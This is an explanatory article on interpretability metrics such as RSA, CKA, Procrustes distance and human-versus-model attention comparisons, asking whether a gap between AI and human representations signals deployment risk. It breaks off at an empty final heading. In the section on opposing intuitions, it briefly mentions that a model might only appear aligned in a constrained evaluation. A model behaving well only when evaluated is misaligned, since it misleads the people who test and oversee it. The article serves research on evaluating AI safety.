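# When a Gap Between AI and Human Understanding Is a Safety Risk: The Validity of Interpretability Metrics

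## What it means to say a model is far from human understanding

An AI model converts its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into numbers and uses them to produce an answer. Researchers can record these numbers, compare how the model and people arrange the same set of items, and express the difference as a score. Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists use such comparisons to judge whether one system is a good model of another. Some people who work on AI safety now want to use them as a warning sign, because they think a model far from human understanding is cause for concern.

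The Neuro-Alignment Gauge is one such proposal, and its stated purpose is to verify AI safety. Its developer, Ninon Lizé Masclef, works at the MIT Media Lab on decoding what people see and imagine from their brain activity. She is also a 2026 fellow of the Foresight Institute, which funds AI safety and neurotechnology research. According to the institute's profile *Ninon Lizé Masclef*, the project is training a large brain-decoding model to serve as "biological ground truth". It will then use the geometry of neural representations, meaning which items lie close together and which far apart, to measure the "cognitive distance" between AI and human imagination.

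The profile doesn't specify a distance at which a model would fail or a harm that a large distance would predict. That is normal for a project at this stage, but it leaves open the main question of when a larger distance would mean more danger. At a minimum, the score would have to measure a real difference in concepts, that difference would have to affect what the model does in use, and the effect would have to hurt someone or make mistakes harder to catch.

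### Inside a model

A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. They change with every input, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed after training. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) compares activations to neural activity in a brain, because they encode what the model is processing but are hard to read.

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. The original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, used 512 numbers per token. These numbers act as coordinates that place each word at a point in a space, where words with related meanings tend to lie near each other. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a token's current list and adds the result back in. *Speech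 and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the usual number of layers as 12 to 96 or more.

The starting embedding of a word is the same wherever the word occurs. The model turns it, layer by layer, into a contextual embedding, which depends on the surrounding text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where "it" refers to the chicken. If the last word were "wide", "it" would refer to the road. A model that processes text from left to right computes its embedding for "it" before reaching the last word, so that embedding may well include aspects of both the chicken and the road.

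Attention weights control this mixing. In the textbook's simplified version, the model compares the current token's list with the list of every token so far by taking a dot product, a single number that grows as the two lists become more alike. A function called softmax turns these numbers into positive proportions that add up to one. The proportions are the attention weights, and the output for token i is the weighted sum

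aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, taken over all j ≤ i,

where xⱼ is the list for token j and αᵢⱼ is the weight that token i puts on it. If "it" puts a weight of 0.4 on "chicken" and 0.01 on "didn't", the new list for "it" contains forty times as large a share of the first as of the second. A real transformer compares learned transformations of the lists instead of the lists themselves. It also runs several of these calculations side by side in each layer, in units called heads, and each head has its own weights. So a single word in a single sentence comes with a great many sets of attention weights, and each one describes a step in a calculation. When psychologists speak of a person's attention they mean something else, for instance where the eyes rest.

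Image models also have layers and activations, and many of them treat patches of a picture much as a language model treats tokens. In both cases, "the model's representation" of a thing is the pattern of activity that encodes it, and the researcher chooses which layer and which of its activations to use.

### How researchers study human concepts

Nobody can observe a person's concepts directly either. Psychologists mostly infer them from behaviour, often starting by asking people how alike two things are, or which of three things is the odd one out. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes how multidimensional scaling turns the answers into a map on which items that people judge similar sit close together. A model's embeddings are also an arrangement of points, so researchers can compare the two. The axes need not match, because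 researchers can check whether pairs that are close in one arrangement are also close in the other (the next section gives the formulas).

Researchers ask about category membership, such as whether a tomato is a vegetable or a bat is a bird, because similarity ratings reveal little about where one concept stops and the next begins. They also ask about typicality, which is how good an example of its category an item is. To most English speakers, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Hebart and colleagues (2020) collected typicality ratings online for words from 27 broad categories. A model could agree with people on every question of membership and still rate the penguin as a more typical bird than the robin.

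People also differ from one another. Cross-cultural psychologists study whether speakers of different languages categorize the world differently, and some developmental psychologists have considered whether a child's concepts can be translated into an adult's. "Far from human understanding" therefore means far from the answers of some particular people, the human reference. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, the later and fuller version of the same paper, Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) warn that making models more human-like can introduce unintended bias through the choice of which humans to imitate.

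### Representation, attention, behaviour and values

People who discuss a gap between AI and human understanding often conflate several differences that can occur separately. The example of an imaginary app that tells foragers which mushrooms are safe to eat will help distinguish them.

The app may represent mushrooms differently from its users. Most people would group them by the colour and shape of the cap, while the app's model might group them by features of the stem. Sucholutsky and colleagues define representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree, so the app and its users would then be poorly aligned. They may also differ in attention, if the users look at the cap while the model draws mostly on the part of the picture showing the base of the stem. Comparing attention does not settle whether representations agree, because two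 people can look at the same spot and see different things there.

A system's behaviour is its output, such as "edible" or "poisonous". Sucholutsky and colleagues point out that two systems with very different representations can produce identical outputs, just as quicksort and bubblesort put a list in the same order by different steps. If two systems give different outputs for the same input, however, they must differ in their representations, in the step from representation to output, or in both. Sucholutsky and colleagues conclude that representational alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for aligned outputs, though they think it may still be useful for achieving them, because what a system represents limits what it can easily learn to do.

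Values concern what a system is trying to bring about, and the vocabulary for them is the least precise. Value alignment is the goal of building AI whose aims match those of people. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers seldom define what a value is, and that current practice mostly consists of recording which outputs people prefer, turning those preferences into a reward, and adjusting the model to increase that reward. A poisoner may know mushrooms exactly as a mycologist does, so the representational distance between them could be close to zero even though their aims differ.

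Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) nevertheless make a serious argument that concepts and values are connected. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, they observe that what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what someone does and infers what that person wants. Suppose it watches a forager who leaves every poisonous mushroom in the ground, in a wood where the poisonous ones all happen to be pale. A system without the concept "poisonous" may learn the wrong value, inferring that the forager dislikes pale mushrooms, and later fetch a deadly dark one in another wood. Rane and colleagues propose inferring the person's concepts and values together. A companion paper, *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), goes further and holds that people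 and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can attempt to align their values.

The argument is good but limited. It treats shared concepts as necessary for learning values correctly, but the poisoner example shows that they are not sufficient. It also concerns only the concepts that matter to the person in the task at hand. A general score over hundreds of everyday objects might show a large gap even if those few concepts match, or a small gap even if one of them is missing.

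### Hazard, harm and risk

"Danger" needs the same care, and safety engineers already define the terms involved. *Safety aspects* (2014), the current edition of a guide for people who write safety standards, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with its severity. That probability depends on how far people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where tolerable means accepted in a given context based on the current values of society. All products have some hazards, and ISO/IEC explicitly reject the popular idea that a safe product has none.

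On these definitions, a representational distance at most indicates a hazard and does not measure risk. If students use the mushroom app in a classroom where nobody eats the specimens, a wrong label does little harm. If foragers use it as their only check before dinner, the same error can kill. If an expert looks through every basket first, the probability of harm falls again. The model and its distance from any human reference are the same in all three cases. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) applies the ISO/IEC definition to the most advanced AI systems and argues that safety is a property of the whole deployed system, including its users and their foreseeable misuse. Singhal is criticizing the safety policies that AI developers write for their own models, but the point applies at least as strongly to a score computed from a model's activations in a laboratory.

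The definition of harm is somewhat narrow for AI. For instance, it does not clearly cover an unfair refusal of a loan. It does accommodate the worry that people may be unable to supervise a system whose concepts they do not share, because poor supervision makes harm harder to avoid or limit. Deployment risk here means the probability and severity of harm when a system is in use.

### Two opposing intuitions

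Many people feel that a system that sorts the world differently from humans will fail where nobody expects it to. This is partly why Foresight Institute funds brain-inspired safety work through its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*. The institute calls the human brain the only working example of a general intelligence that stays aligned with human values, and hopes to keep AI from developing "alien reasoning".

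A gap between a model's understanding and ours matters because of how people test systems, whether or not human understanding is admirable. Testers choose cases that seem different to them and skip cases that seem the same. Suppose the mushroom model has learned to recognise the pine needles under the edible species in its training photographs. Testers who use more photographs from the same woods will find nothing wrong. The model then fails on a photograph from somebody's garden, even though any person would say it shows the same mushroom as the photographs from the woods. Good test results therefore give limited reassurance. Sucholutsky and colleagues make this point about value alignment, saying that watching outputs cannot show whether a model will stay aligned or only appears aligned in a constrained evaluation. This is a reason to want a measurement of what happens inside the model.

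The opposite intuition is that experts are often useful because they sort the world differently. A mycologist checks for a death cap by digging up the base of the stem to look for a sac, rather than going by the cap. This way of grouping mushrooms seems odd to a beginner, but it saves lives. Cheung (2026), in *Beneficial Misalignment*, argues that resemblance to people is a fair proxy for competence while an AI system performs at or below the human level, but that beyond that level, requiring resemblance limits what the system can achieve. The example is Move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a human player, and it helped AlphaGo win the game. Cheung would judge systems by whether they achieve the goals people care about, and would keep resemblance to the brain as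 a standard for models meant to explain the brain.

Move 37 is weaker evidence about safety than about capability. Nobody can tell from one unusual move how far AlphaGo's representations were from a human player's. Go also has a final score, so everyone could see that the move worked, but a forager who gets a strange answer from the app has no such score to check before eating. Judging a model by its outcomes works well when outcomes are quick to observe and mistakes do little harm, but an early warning matters least in those uses.

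Both intuitions can be right, but about different models. One app sorts mushrooms by the pine needles around them, and another sorts them by the sac at the base of the stem. Both groupings would surprise an ordinary forager and could be equally far from the forager's own, but relying on the app that uses pine needles will eventually get somebody poisoned.

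## Measuring distance between representations

A researcher can score how far each mushroom app is from an ordinary forager by checking whether the app and the forager treat the same pairs of mushrooms as alike. A common method is representational similarity analysis (RSA). Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, point out that comparing activity directly would require deciding which neuron corresponds to which unit of the model. RSA avoids the need for this mapping, which is difficult to find and generally requires a separate set of data.

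### Representational similarity analysis

The researcher first chooses n items, such as photographs of n mushrooms. The next step is to work out, for each system separately, how different every pair of items is. With a model, the researcher feeds in each item, records the activations at some layer, and computes the dissimilarity of items i and j as

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − r(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two lists of activations and r is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between them. Many researchers use the straight-line distance between the two points instead. With people, the numbers can come from similarity ratings, from how often people confuse the two items, or from applying the same formula to brain activity. Each system now has a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix. Its diagonal is zero, because an item does not differ from itself, and its two halves mirror each other, which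 leaves m = n(n − 1)/2 separate numbers.

The last step is to correlate the model's m numbers with the people's. The usual choice is Spearman's rank correlation. The researcher ranks each system's pairs from most alike (1) to most different (m), takes the difference d between the two ranks of each pair, and computes

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1)),

as long as there are no ties. A ρ of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order, so 1 − ρ can serve as the representational distance.

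Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend comparing dissimilarities by rank because there is no good reason to expect a linear relationship between a model's dissimilarities and those measured in a brain. They also warn about ties, which arise when a model only sorts items into categories and treats all pairs within a category as equally alike. In a simulation where they knew the true model, two crude category models scored higher than it on Spearman's ρ but not on Kendall's τ_A, another rank correlation.

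### An example with four mushrooms

Suppose the researcher chooses four mushrooms. A is the edible field mushroom, and B is the deadly destroying angel, which resembles A. C is the edible chanterelle, and D is the poisonous jack-o'-lantern, which resembles C. The table gives invented ranks for the six pairs. The ranks are based on looks for ordinary people and model L, toxicity for model T, and the background of the photograph for model S.

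| Pair | People | Model L (looks) | Model T (toxicity) | Model S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| AC | 5 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| AD | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| BC | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| BD | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| CD | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| ρ with people | | 0.94 | −0.66 | −0.83 |

Model L's ranking matches people's except that AC and AD are swapped. Those two ranks are each off by one, so Σd² is 2 and ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(6 × 35) = 0.94. For T, Σd² is 58, and for S it is 64.

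T's and S's representations are both far from people's, but for opposite reasons. T puts the two edible species closest together, then the two poisonous ones, and keeps each species furthest from its look-alike. S puts the edible field mushroom next to the poisonous jack-o'-lantern because the photographer found both on grass, and the deadly destroying angel next to the edible chanterelle because both stood among dead leaves. Anyone who saw only the two scores would probably guess that the models had much the same problem. L has by far the best score and, like people, places the field mushroom closest to the destroying angel.

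Real studies need more than four items. There are only 24 ways to shuffle the labels of four mushrooms, so even a perfect match would occur by chance about once in 24 tries. Nili and colleagues' software requires at least 20 items for a significance test that shuffles labels.

### CKA and Procrustes distance

RSA with Spearman's ρ uses only the order of the dissimilarities. Two popular alternatives use more of the information. Both start from a table X for one system, with a row for each item and a column for each unit of activity, and a table Y for the other. The researcher first subtracts each column's average from every entry in that column.

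Centred kernel alignment (CKA) entered wide use for neural networks after Kornblith and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for that purpose. Like RSA, it compares items within each system first. Let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of rows i and j of X, and Mᵢⱼ the dot product of the same rows of Y. In its simplest, linear form,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼMᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Mᵢⱼ²),

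where each sum runs over all i and j. This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables of dot products. It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the tables match apart from overall scale. The systems may have different numbers of units, but they must have received the same items. CKA also passed a basic check that several older scores failed, according to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). When researchers train the same network twice from different random starting points, corresponding layers ought to come out as similar, and with CKA they do.

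Procrustes distance compares the two arrangements of points themselves:

d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖, taken over all rotations and reflections Q,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Imagine printing two maps of the mushrooms on transparent sheets. You turn and flip one sheet until each mushroom lies as near as possible to its counterpart on the other, then measure the gaps that remain. In one common version, the researcher first scales both tables to the same overall size. Procrustes distance is also a distance in the strict sense. For instance, the distance from a model to one person can never exceed the distance from the model to a second person plus the distance between the two people. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, worked out a whole family of scores with this property.

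Rotating, reflecting, shifting or evenly enlarging one system's whole arrangement leaves CKA unchanged. It also leaves Procrustes distance unchanged if the researcher includes the scaling step, and RSA if the dissimilarities are straight-line distances. Spearman-based RSA also stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the dissimilarities, such as squaring them all. If the researcher uses correlation to calculate the dissimilarities, RSA stays the same when all of an item's activations grow by the same factor or the same amount, but some rotations can alter it.

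All three scores can change when one direction stretches more than the others. Suppose a model has a strong signal for cap colour and a faint one for toxicity. Amplifying the toxicity signal tenfold moves the edible mushrooms away from the poisonous ones, but it adds no information, since anyone reading the activations could amplify the signal themselves. An older method, canonical correlation analysis, gives the same score before and after. It suits research on what information a system contains, while the other three suit research on which differences the system represents most strongly.

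*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 measures on six tests where there were grounds for saying which networks a measure should rate as similar. No measure did best throughout. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for models that process graphs. Two versions of Procrustes distance that differed only in the scaling step often gave substantially different results.

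In one test, which resembles the problem with model S, Klabunde and colleagues added a feature to the training data that gave away the answer, then checked whether each measure could separate networks that had learned to rely on it to different degrees. RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance all scored a perfect 1.00 in the example with an image network, but 0.47, 0.38 and 0.43 respectively in the example with a language network. It therefore seems unwise to report a single measure without saying why it suits the question. A later section covers how these scores mislead.

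### How far language models are from people

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of language models with classic data on human categories. The researchers digitised three studies from the 1970s in which psychologists asked people about everyday categories such as furniture and birds. Together, the studies covered 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers then took each item's embedding from more than 40 models.

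To test category membership, they used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group each model's embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the match between clusters and categories by adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. The score was about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Model size mattered surprisingly little. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

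The embeddings matched human judgments of typicality much less closely. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this with people's typicality ratings. For most models the correlation was below 0.2. The embeddings therefore reflect that robins and penguins are both birds, but only weakly reflect that a robin is a more typical bird.

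The typicality figure comes from static embeddings, which a model looks up before it processes any context. Much of what a model can work out about robins may appear only in later layers. Shani and colleagues also checked the layer whose clusters best matched human categories and found even weaker typicality correlations. That makes the result harder to dismiss, though a layer that separates birds from furniture well isn't necessarily the best one for finding differences among birds. The method needs access to embeddings, so the study had to exclude closed frontier models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

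The paper's broader claim is that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, but lose nuance in doing so. Its measure of efficiency rewards clusters whose members lie close together. The models' clusters came from k-means, which is designed to produce such clusters, so the measure favored them over categories that people formed for other reasons. This makes the comparison weaker evidence of a difference between minds and models than the typicality result. The efficiency score also did not correlate with performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

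Researchers can avoid the problem of access by asking a model questions, as they would a person. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) did this with 77 open models in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. They asked each model 35,000 times which of two things is more similar to a third, using 128 concrete objects such as a lion, a banjo and a car. They turned each model's answers into a map with 30 dimensions and used a Procrustes fit to compare it with a map derived from 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. They scored each model by the share of the variation in the human map that its fitted map accounted for. CKA and RSA gave closely related results.

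Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, was among the strongest predictors of a human-like map, while the number of parameters had limited influence. This training may reorganise a model's concepts to resemble ours, or untuned models may be worse at answering questions, which would make their maps noisier. The study can't fully separate these explanations because it inferred the maps from the models' answers. It does show that a gap in static embeddings need not appear when a model is asked to compare things.

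The wording of the task matters even for the newest models. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on abstract words such as "justice". When asked for whatever properties or situations came to mind, the models gave more word associations than people do and fewer emotions and inner states. The best correlation with people was about 0.38, whereas two groups of people would agree at above 0.9. But when the models rated words directly on dimensions such as emotion, the best one came within about 0.1 of the human level. So the models seem to have most of the relevant knowledge, but they don't draw on it as people do when they answer freely. A single figure for the distance between models and people would hide this difference between having the knowledge and using it.

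### Which humans?

Suppose the researcher keeps the same models but replaces the ordinary foragers with a toxicologist who ranks the pairs exactly as model T does. T's correlation with the human reference rises from −0.66 to 1, and L's falls from 0.94 to −0.77. Model S has no information about poison, but its correlation rises to 0.43 because the photo backgrounds also happen to separate the look-alikes.

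When people differ only through carelessness, the average of their rankings is better than any one person's. When they hold different concepts, the average may not match what any of them thinks. For example, if the researcher averages the ranks of one forager and one toxicologist, the most similar pair becomes the destroying angel and the jack-o'-lantern, which neither person ranked first.

Researchers deal with part of this problem by estimating a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how far people agree with one another. Nili and colleagues bracket it between two figures. Let Dₖ be the matrix of person k, out of N people. Then

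upper bound = (1/N) Σ ρ(Dₖ, average of everyone),
lower bound = (1/N) Σ ρ(Dₖ, average of everyone except k).

The upper bound is slightly too high because the average includes each person's own answers, and the lower bound is slightly too low because it predicts each person from a limited number of others. If a model falls short of the ceiling, it fails to capture something about people. If it reaches a ceiling of only 0.5, the human data are too noisy or too varied to show whether anything is missing. A simpler baseline is to split the participants at random and compare the halves, as *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) does for idioms and slang.

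The human ceiling, meaning how closely people agree with one another, has to be calculated the same way as the model's score, whether from individuals or from averages. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2024) compared eight people's ratings of all 2,211 pairs of 67 words with ratings of the same pairs by GPT-4o and other models. Correlations between individual people ranged from 0.36 to 0.65, with a median of 0.50, while GPT-4o's average ratings correlated with the people's average at 0.74 to 0.76. Averaging removes individual quirks and so raises the correlation, which means the higher figures don't show that GPT-4o is more human than humans. When single runs of the models were compared with single people, the best match was 0.63, and many runs fell within the range of agreement between people. Eight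 raters is also a very small sample.

### Close to everyone, with too little variety

The distance between two sets of answers can be low even when one set is more varied than the other. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz (2026) studied 25 sensitive concepts related to violence, discrimination, mental health and technology. People in a large existing dataset had given the first three words that came to mind for each concept. Durstewitz gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same task 20 times per concept, converted all the answers into embeddings with a separate language model, and measured the distances between them.

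For 22 of the 25 concepts, the model was closer on average to a given person than people were to each other. It was further away for "suicide", and there was no significant difference for "gender" or "addiction". But the distances among people's answers varied about 3.4 times as much as the distances among the model's answers.

These two results are consistent. If people's answers vary around an average with variance σ², the expected squared distance is 2σ² between two randomly chosen people but only σ² between a person and the average answer. A system that always gave the average answer would therefore be closer to a typical person than another person would be, without reflecting any of the disagreement among people. For a concept such as discrimination, that disagreement may matter most to the system's users. Durstewitz presents the study as a proof of concept, and it covers one model,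 one prompt wording and a task that captures only quick associations.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) found a similar pattern for emotions, with more models and a richer task. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University wrote 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. They asked 72 people in the US and eight models to imagine being in the scenarios and rate them on 17 questions, such as how pleasant the situation was or how much effort it took. The broad layout of the emotions was similar for models and people, but every model placed different emotions further apart than people did and rated instances of the same emotion more uniformly.

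The researchers then trained a simple classifier to guess the emotion from the ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.26 with people's ratings and 0.63 to 0.80 with the models'. Models from different companies also agreed with one another more than random groups of people did.

Noise in the human data could produce some of this, because careless ratings would blur the boundaries between emotions, and individual raters agreed only modestly. However, the average profiles of the emotions correlated at 0.91 between random halves of the participants, and people who differed from others on one half of their scenarios tended to differ in the same way on the other half. Much of the human variety therefore seems to be real.

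Durstewitz suggests that training on human preferences may pull models towards an average person. The emotion study gives some reason to doubt that this fully explains the results. In OLMo 3, the one model family whose training stages the researchers could inspect, ratings within each emotion were already too uniform after the initial training on text. The sharp separation between emotions appeared in a middle training stage heavy on reasoning data, and later alignment training changed little. Telling models to answer as people of different nationalities did not help either. Assigning them extreme personalities reduced the separation, but the personalities that reduced it most also moved the models' ratings further from those of people in general.

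## Measuring distance between human and model attention

An attention distance compares which words of a text, or which parts of a picture, people and a model focus on, whereas the scores in the previous section compare how they arrange a set of items. It is an appealing warning sign because attention maps are easy to read. If the mushroom app's map is brightest on the pine needles, a reader can see that the app may be relying on the background. But the map depends on many choices by the researcher, and since 2019 researchers have disputed whether attention weights show what a model's answer depends on.

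### From gaze and weights to distributions

An eye tracker records fixations, the short pauses in which the eyes take in information. For text, researchers assign each fixation to the nearest word and add up the durations to get each word's total reading time. They then divide these times by the passage's total to get shares that sum to one. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) did this in *OASST-ETC Dataset* with 24 people who read pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better one. On average, the readers skipped about half the words. For pictures, researchers map where each viewer looked by putting a blurred spot at each point, then average the maps of all viewers. They can then scale the result to sum to one.

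Eye tracking needs costly equipment and raises privacy concerns. Many projects therefore use gaze predicted by a model, according to a review by Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis (2025), *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models*. Predicted gaze can miss differences that appear in real gaze. In the chatbot study, people spent longer per word on answers that the source dataset marked as rejected. For answers on which participants' annotations were unanimous, this difference was still significant in the real gaze data but not in the predicted data.

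Researchers also have to condense a transformer's many sets of attention weights. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took one layer, averaged the weights across its heads and added up the attention each token received. They left out special tokens, such as the markers some models put at the start of a text, and combined the remaining tokens into words.

For image models, a common method is attention rollout, which follows the weights through all the layers. The researcher averages the heads in each layer to get a table A, adds the identity matrix I (because part of each token's list passes through the layer unchanged), and rescales each row to sum to one. Multiplying the resulting tables Â gives

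R = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁,

where L is the number of layers. Many image models have an extra token that collects information for the final answer, and its row in R gives a share for every patch of the picture.

### An example with five words

Suppose people read the warning "Never eat these white mushrooms" and spend 250, 200, 0, 150 and 400 milliseconds on its five words. The table shows each word's share of the total time, with invented attention shares for two models. Model P's shares roughly match the readers'. Model Q puts 60% of its weight on the first word and distributes the other 40% exactly as P does.

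| | Never | eat | these | white | mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (h) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Model P | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Model Q | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Researchers can correlate a model's shares m with people's shares h, either directly (Pearson) or by rank (Spearman). They can also compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(h‖m) = Σ hᵢ ln(hᵢ / mᵢ),

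which is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) is the average of (mᵢ − mean of m) / (standard deviation of m) over the places where people looked. It is positive if the model gives those places more weight than average.

| Score | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| NSS | 0.38 | 0.18 |
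| KL(h‖m) | 0.06 | 0.45 |

The two models are equally close to people by rank correlation, because each differs from people's order by one swap of neighbouring ranks. Q is about seven times as far from people as the other model by KL divergence, although the two models differ only in the extra weight on "Never".

The direction of the KL divergence matters too. KL(m‖h) is infinite for both models because they give some attention to "these", which people skipped. A common remedy is to add a tiny constant to every share. With a constant of 10⁻¹⁰, "these" alone adds about 1.0 to P's score, far more than the other four words combined, and a smaller constant would add even more.

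### Two different things called attention

A person's eyes can rest on only one place at a time, so lingering on one word leaves less time for others, while a transformer processes all the patches of an image in parallel. Raising one of its attention weights lowers others because softmax makes them sum to one, which need not reflect limited capacity.

The closest machine equivalent of gaze is a hard-attention model, which receives a picture as a series of small glimpses and selects where to look next. *EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) trained such a model to classify images without human gaze data. A version with a strong image processor, but without the mechanisms that regulate its glimpses, reached 70% accuracy. A version with those mechanisms but without the strong processor reached only 62%, though its glimpses moved more like human eyes. The full model reached 80% and was also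 relatively human-like. Accuracy and human-like looking are therefore separate properties, even in a hard-attention model.

With ordinary transformers, gaze and attention weights can also agree for uninteresting reasons. In the chatbot study, the correlation between a word's length and its total reading time was about 0.43. Long words often consist of several tokens, so adding up the attention on tokens tends to give long words more weight too. Position also matters in models that process text from left to right, because every later token can attend to the first token, but no earlier token can attend to the last. If a head spreads its attention evenly over every token available to it, the first word of a five-word sentence with one token per word receives 46% of the total attention and the last word receives 4%.

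### Which layer and which head?

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that how closely a model's attention matches that of human readers depends heavily on the layer. In models such as BERT, which process text in both directions, the match was best in the first layer. In most left-to-right models, it was weak in the early layers and best in the middle and upper ones. They used each model's best-matching layer for their main comparison, so each result there is a best case.

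*Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization* (2021) used linear regression to predict people's reading time for each word from the attention weights of all 144 heads of a transformer (12 layers with 12 heads each). The prediction accuracy was about 0.5, compared with about 0.1 for the attention weights of an older type of model. The regression combined the heads in whatever proportions best fit the reading times. The result therefore shows that the attention weights contain information about human reading, but not whether the model uses the heads in those proportions.

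In the chatbot study, more capable models did not match people's reading more closely. Llama 3 and 3.1 matched it less well than the older Llama 2, and the BERT models matched it best. The study did not test whether attention distance measures danger, so these results don't show that the BERT models are the safest.

### Attention sinks

Real language models often have the same quirk as model Q. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token, usually the first, that attracts a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that sinks persist even when the text consists of random tokens. In Llama-2-7B, the first token gets little attention in the earliest layers. At around layer 2, its share of attention and the size of its activations both rise sharply.

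The usual explanation for attention sinks is that softmax has to distribute all of a head's attention weight even when no token is relevant. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) says that early tokens absorb the surplus because all later tokens can attend to them. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the first token never receives information from other tokens through attention, which makes it a stable anchor. That review also cautions that research on sinks is recent and lacks definitive answers.

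Leaving the sink in exaggerates the distance between model and human attention, so researchers might delete it and rescale the other weights, which would make model Q identical to P apart from the first word. This is reasonable if the sink only holds surplus weight, but it may discard part of what the model uses. Removing sinks while a left-to-right model is running can severely damage its performance, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink carries information about the whole input that shapes the output.

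Dropping the first token doesn't always remove the problem either. *Surgery* (2026) shows that one version of Llama 3 has a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. In diffusion language models, which revise a whole text repeatedly instead of writing from left to right, sinks move around and often land on blank spaces, according to *One Token Is Enough* (2026). Models that process images can also have sinks on patches that show almost nothing. Some newer designs reduce sinks by adding gates to the attention mechanism, as *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes. A model with gates could therefore score as more human-like than one without them, even if both relied on the same words.

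### Do attention weights explain outputs?

Jain and Wallace (2019) showed that replacing a model's attention weights with very different ones could leave its prediction unchanged. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing high-attention tokens from a model's input often made little difference, while removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused catastrophic failures.

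Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. This is a fair defence of using attention maps to understand a model, but it gives little support for treating a gap between human and model attention as a warning sign. If very different attention weights can produce the same output, a model whose attention differs greatly from people's can behave exactly as it would if its attention were similar.

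*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes a limitation of the early experiments, which mostly used models built to classify text, unlike today's chatbots. It describes the question as still contested. Some attention heads do have recognisable functions. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) cites evidence that certain heads track grammatical relations between words, and that attention follows grammar most closely in the middle layers.

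Many researchers have since moved from inspecting attention weights to altering an attention head, or deleting the most-attended part of the input, and observing the output. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) checks its attention-based explanations by removing the most-attended sentences from a legal case and seeing whether the predicted statute changes. Such a check can show that an answer depends on a passage, which a comparison with human gaze cannot show.

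### Gaze in safety-relevant scenes

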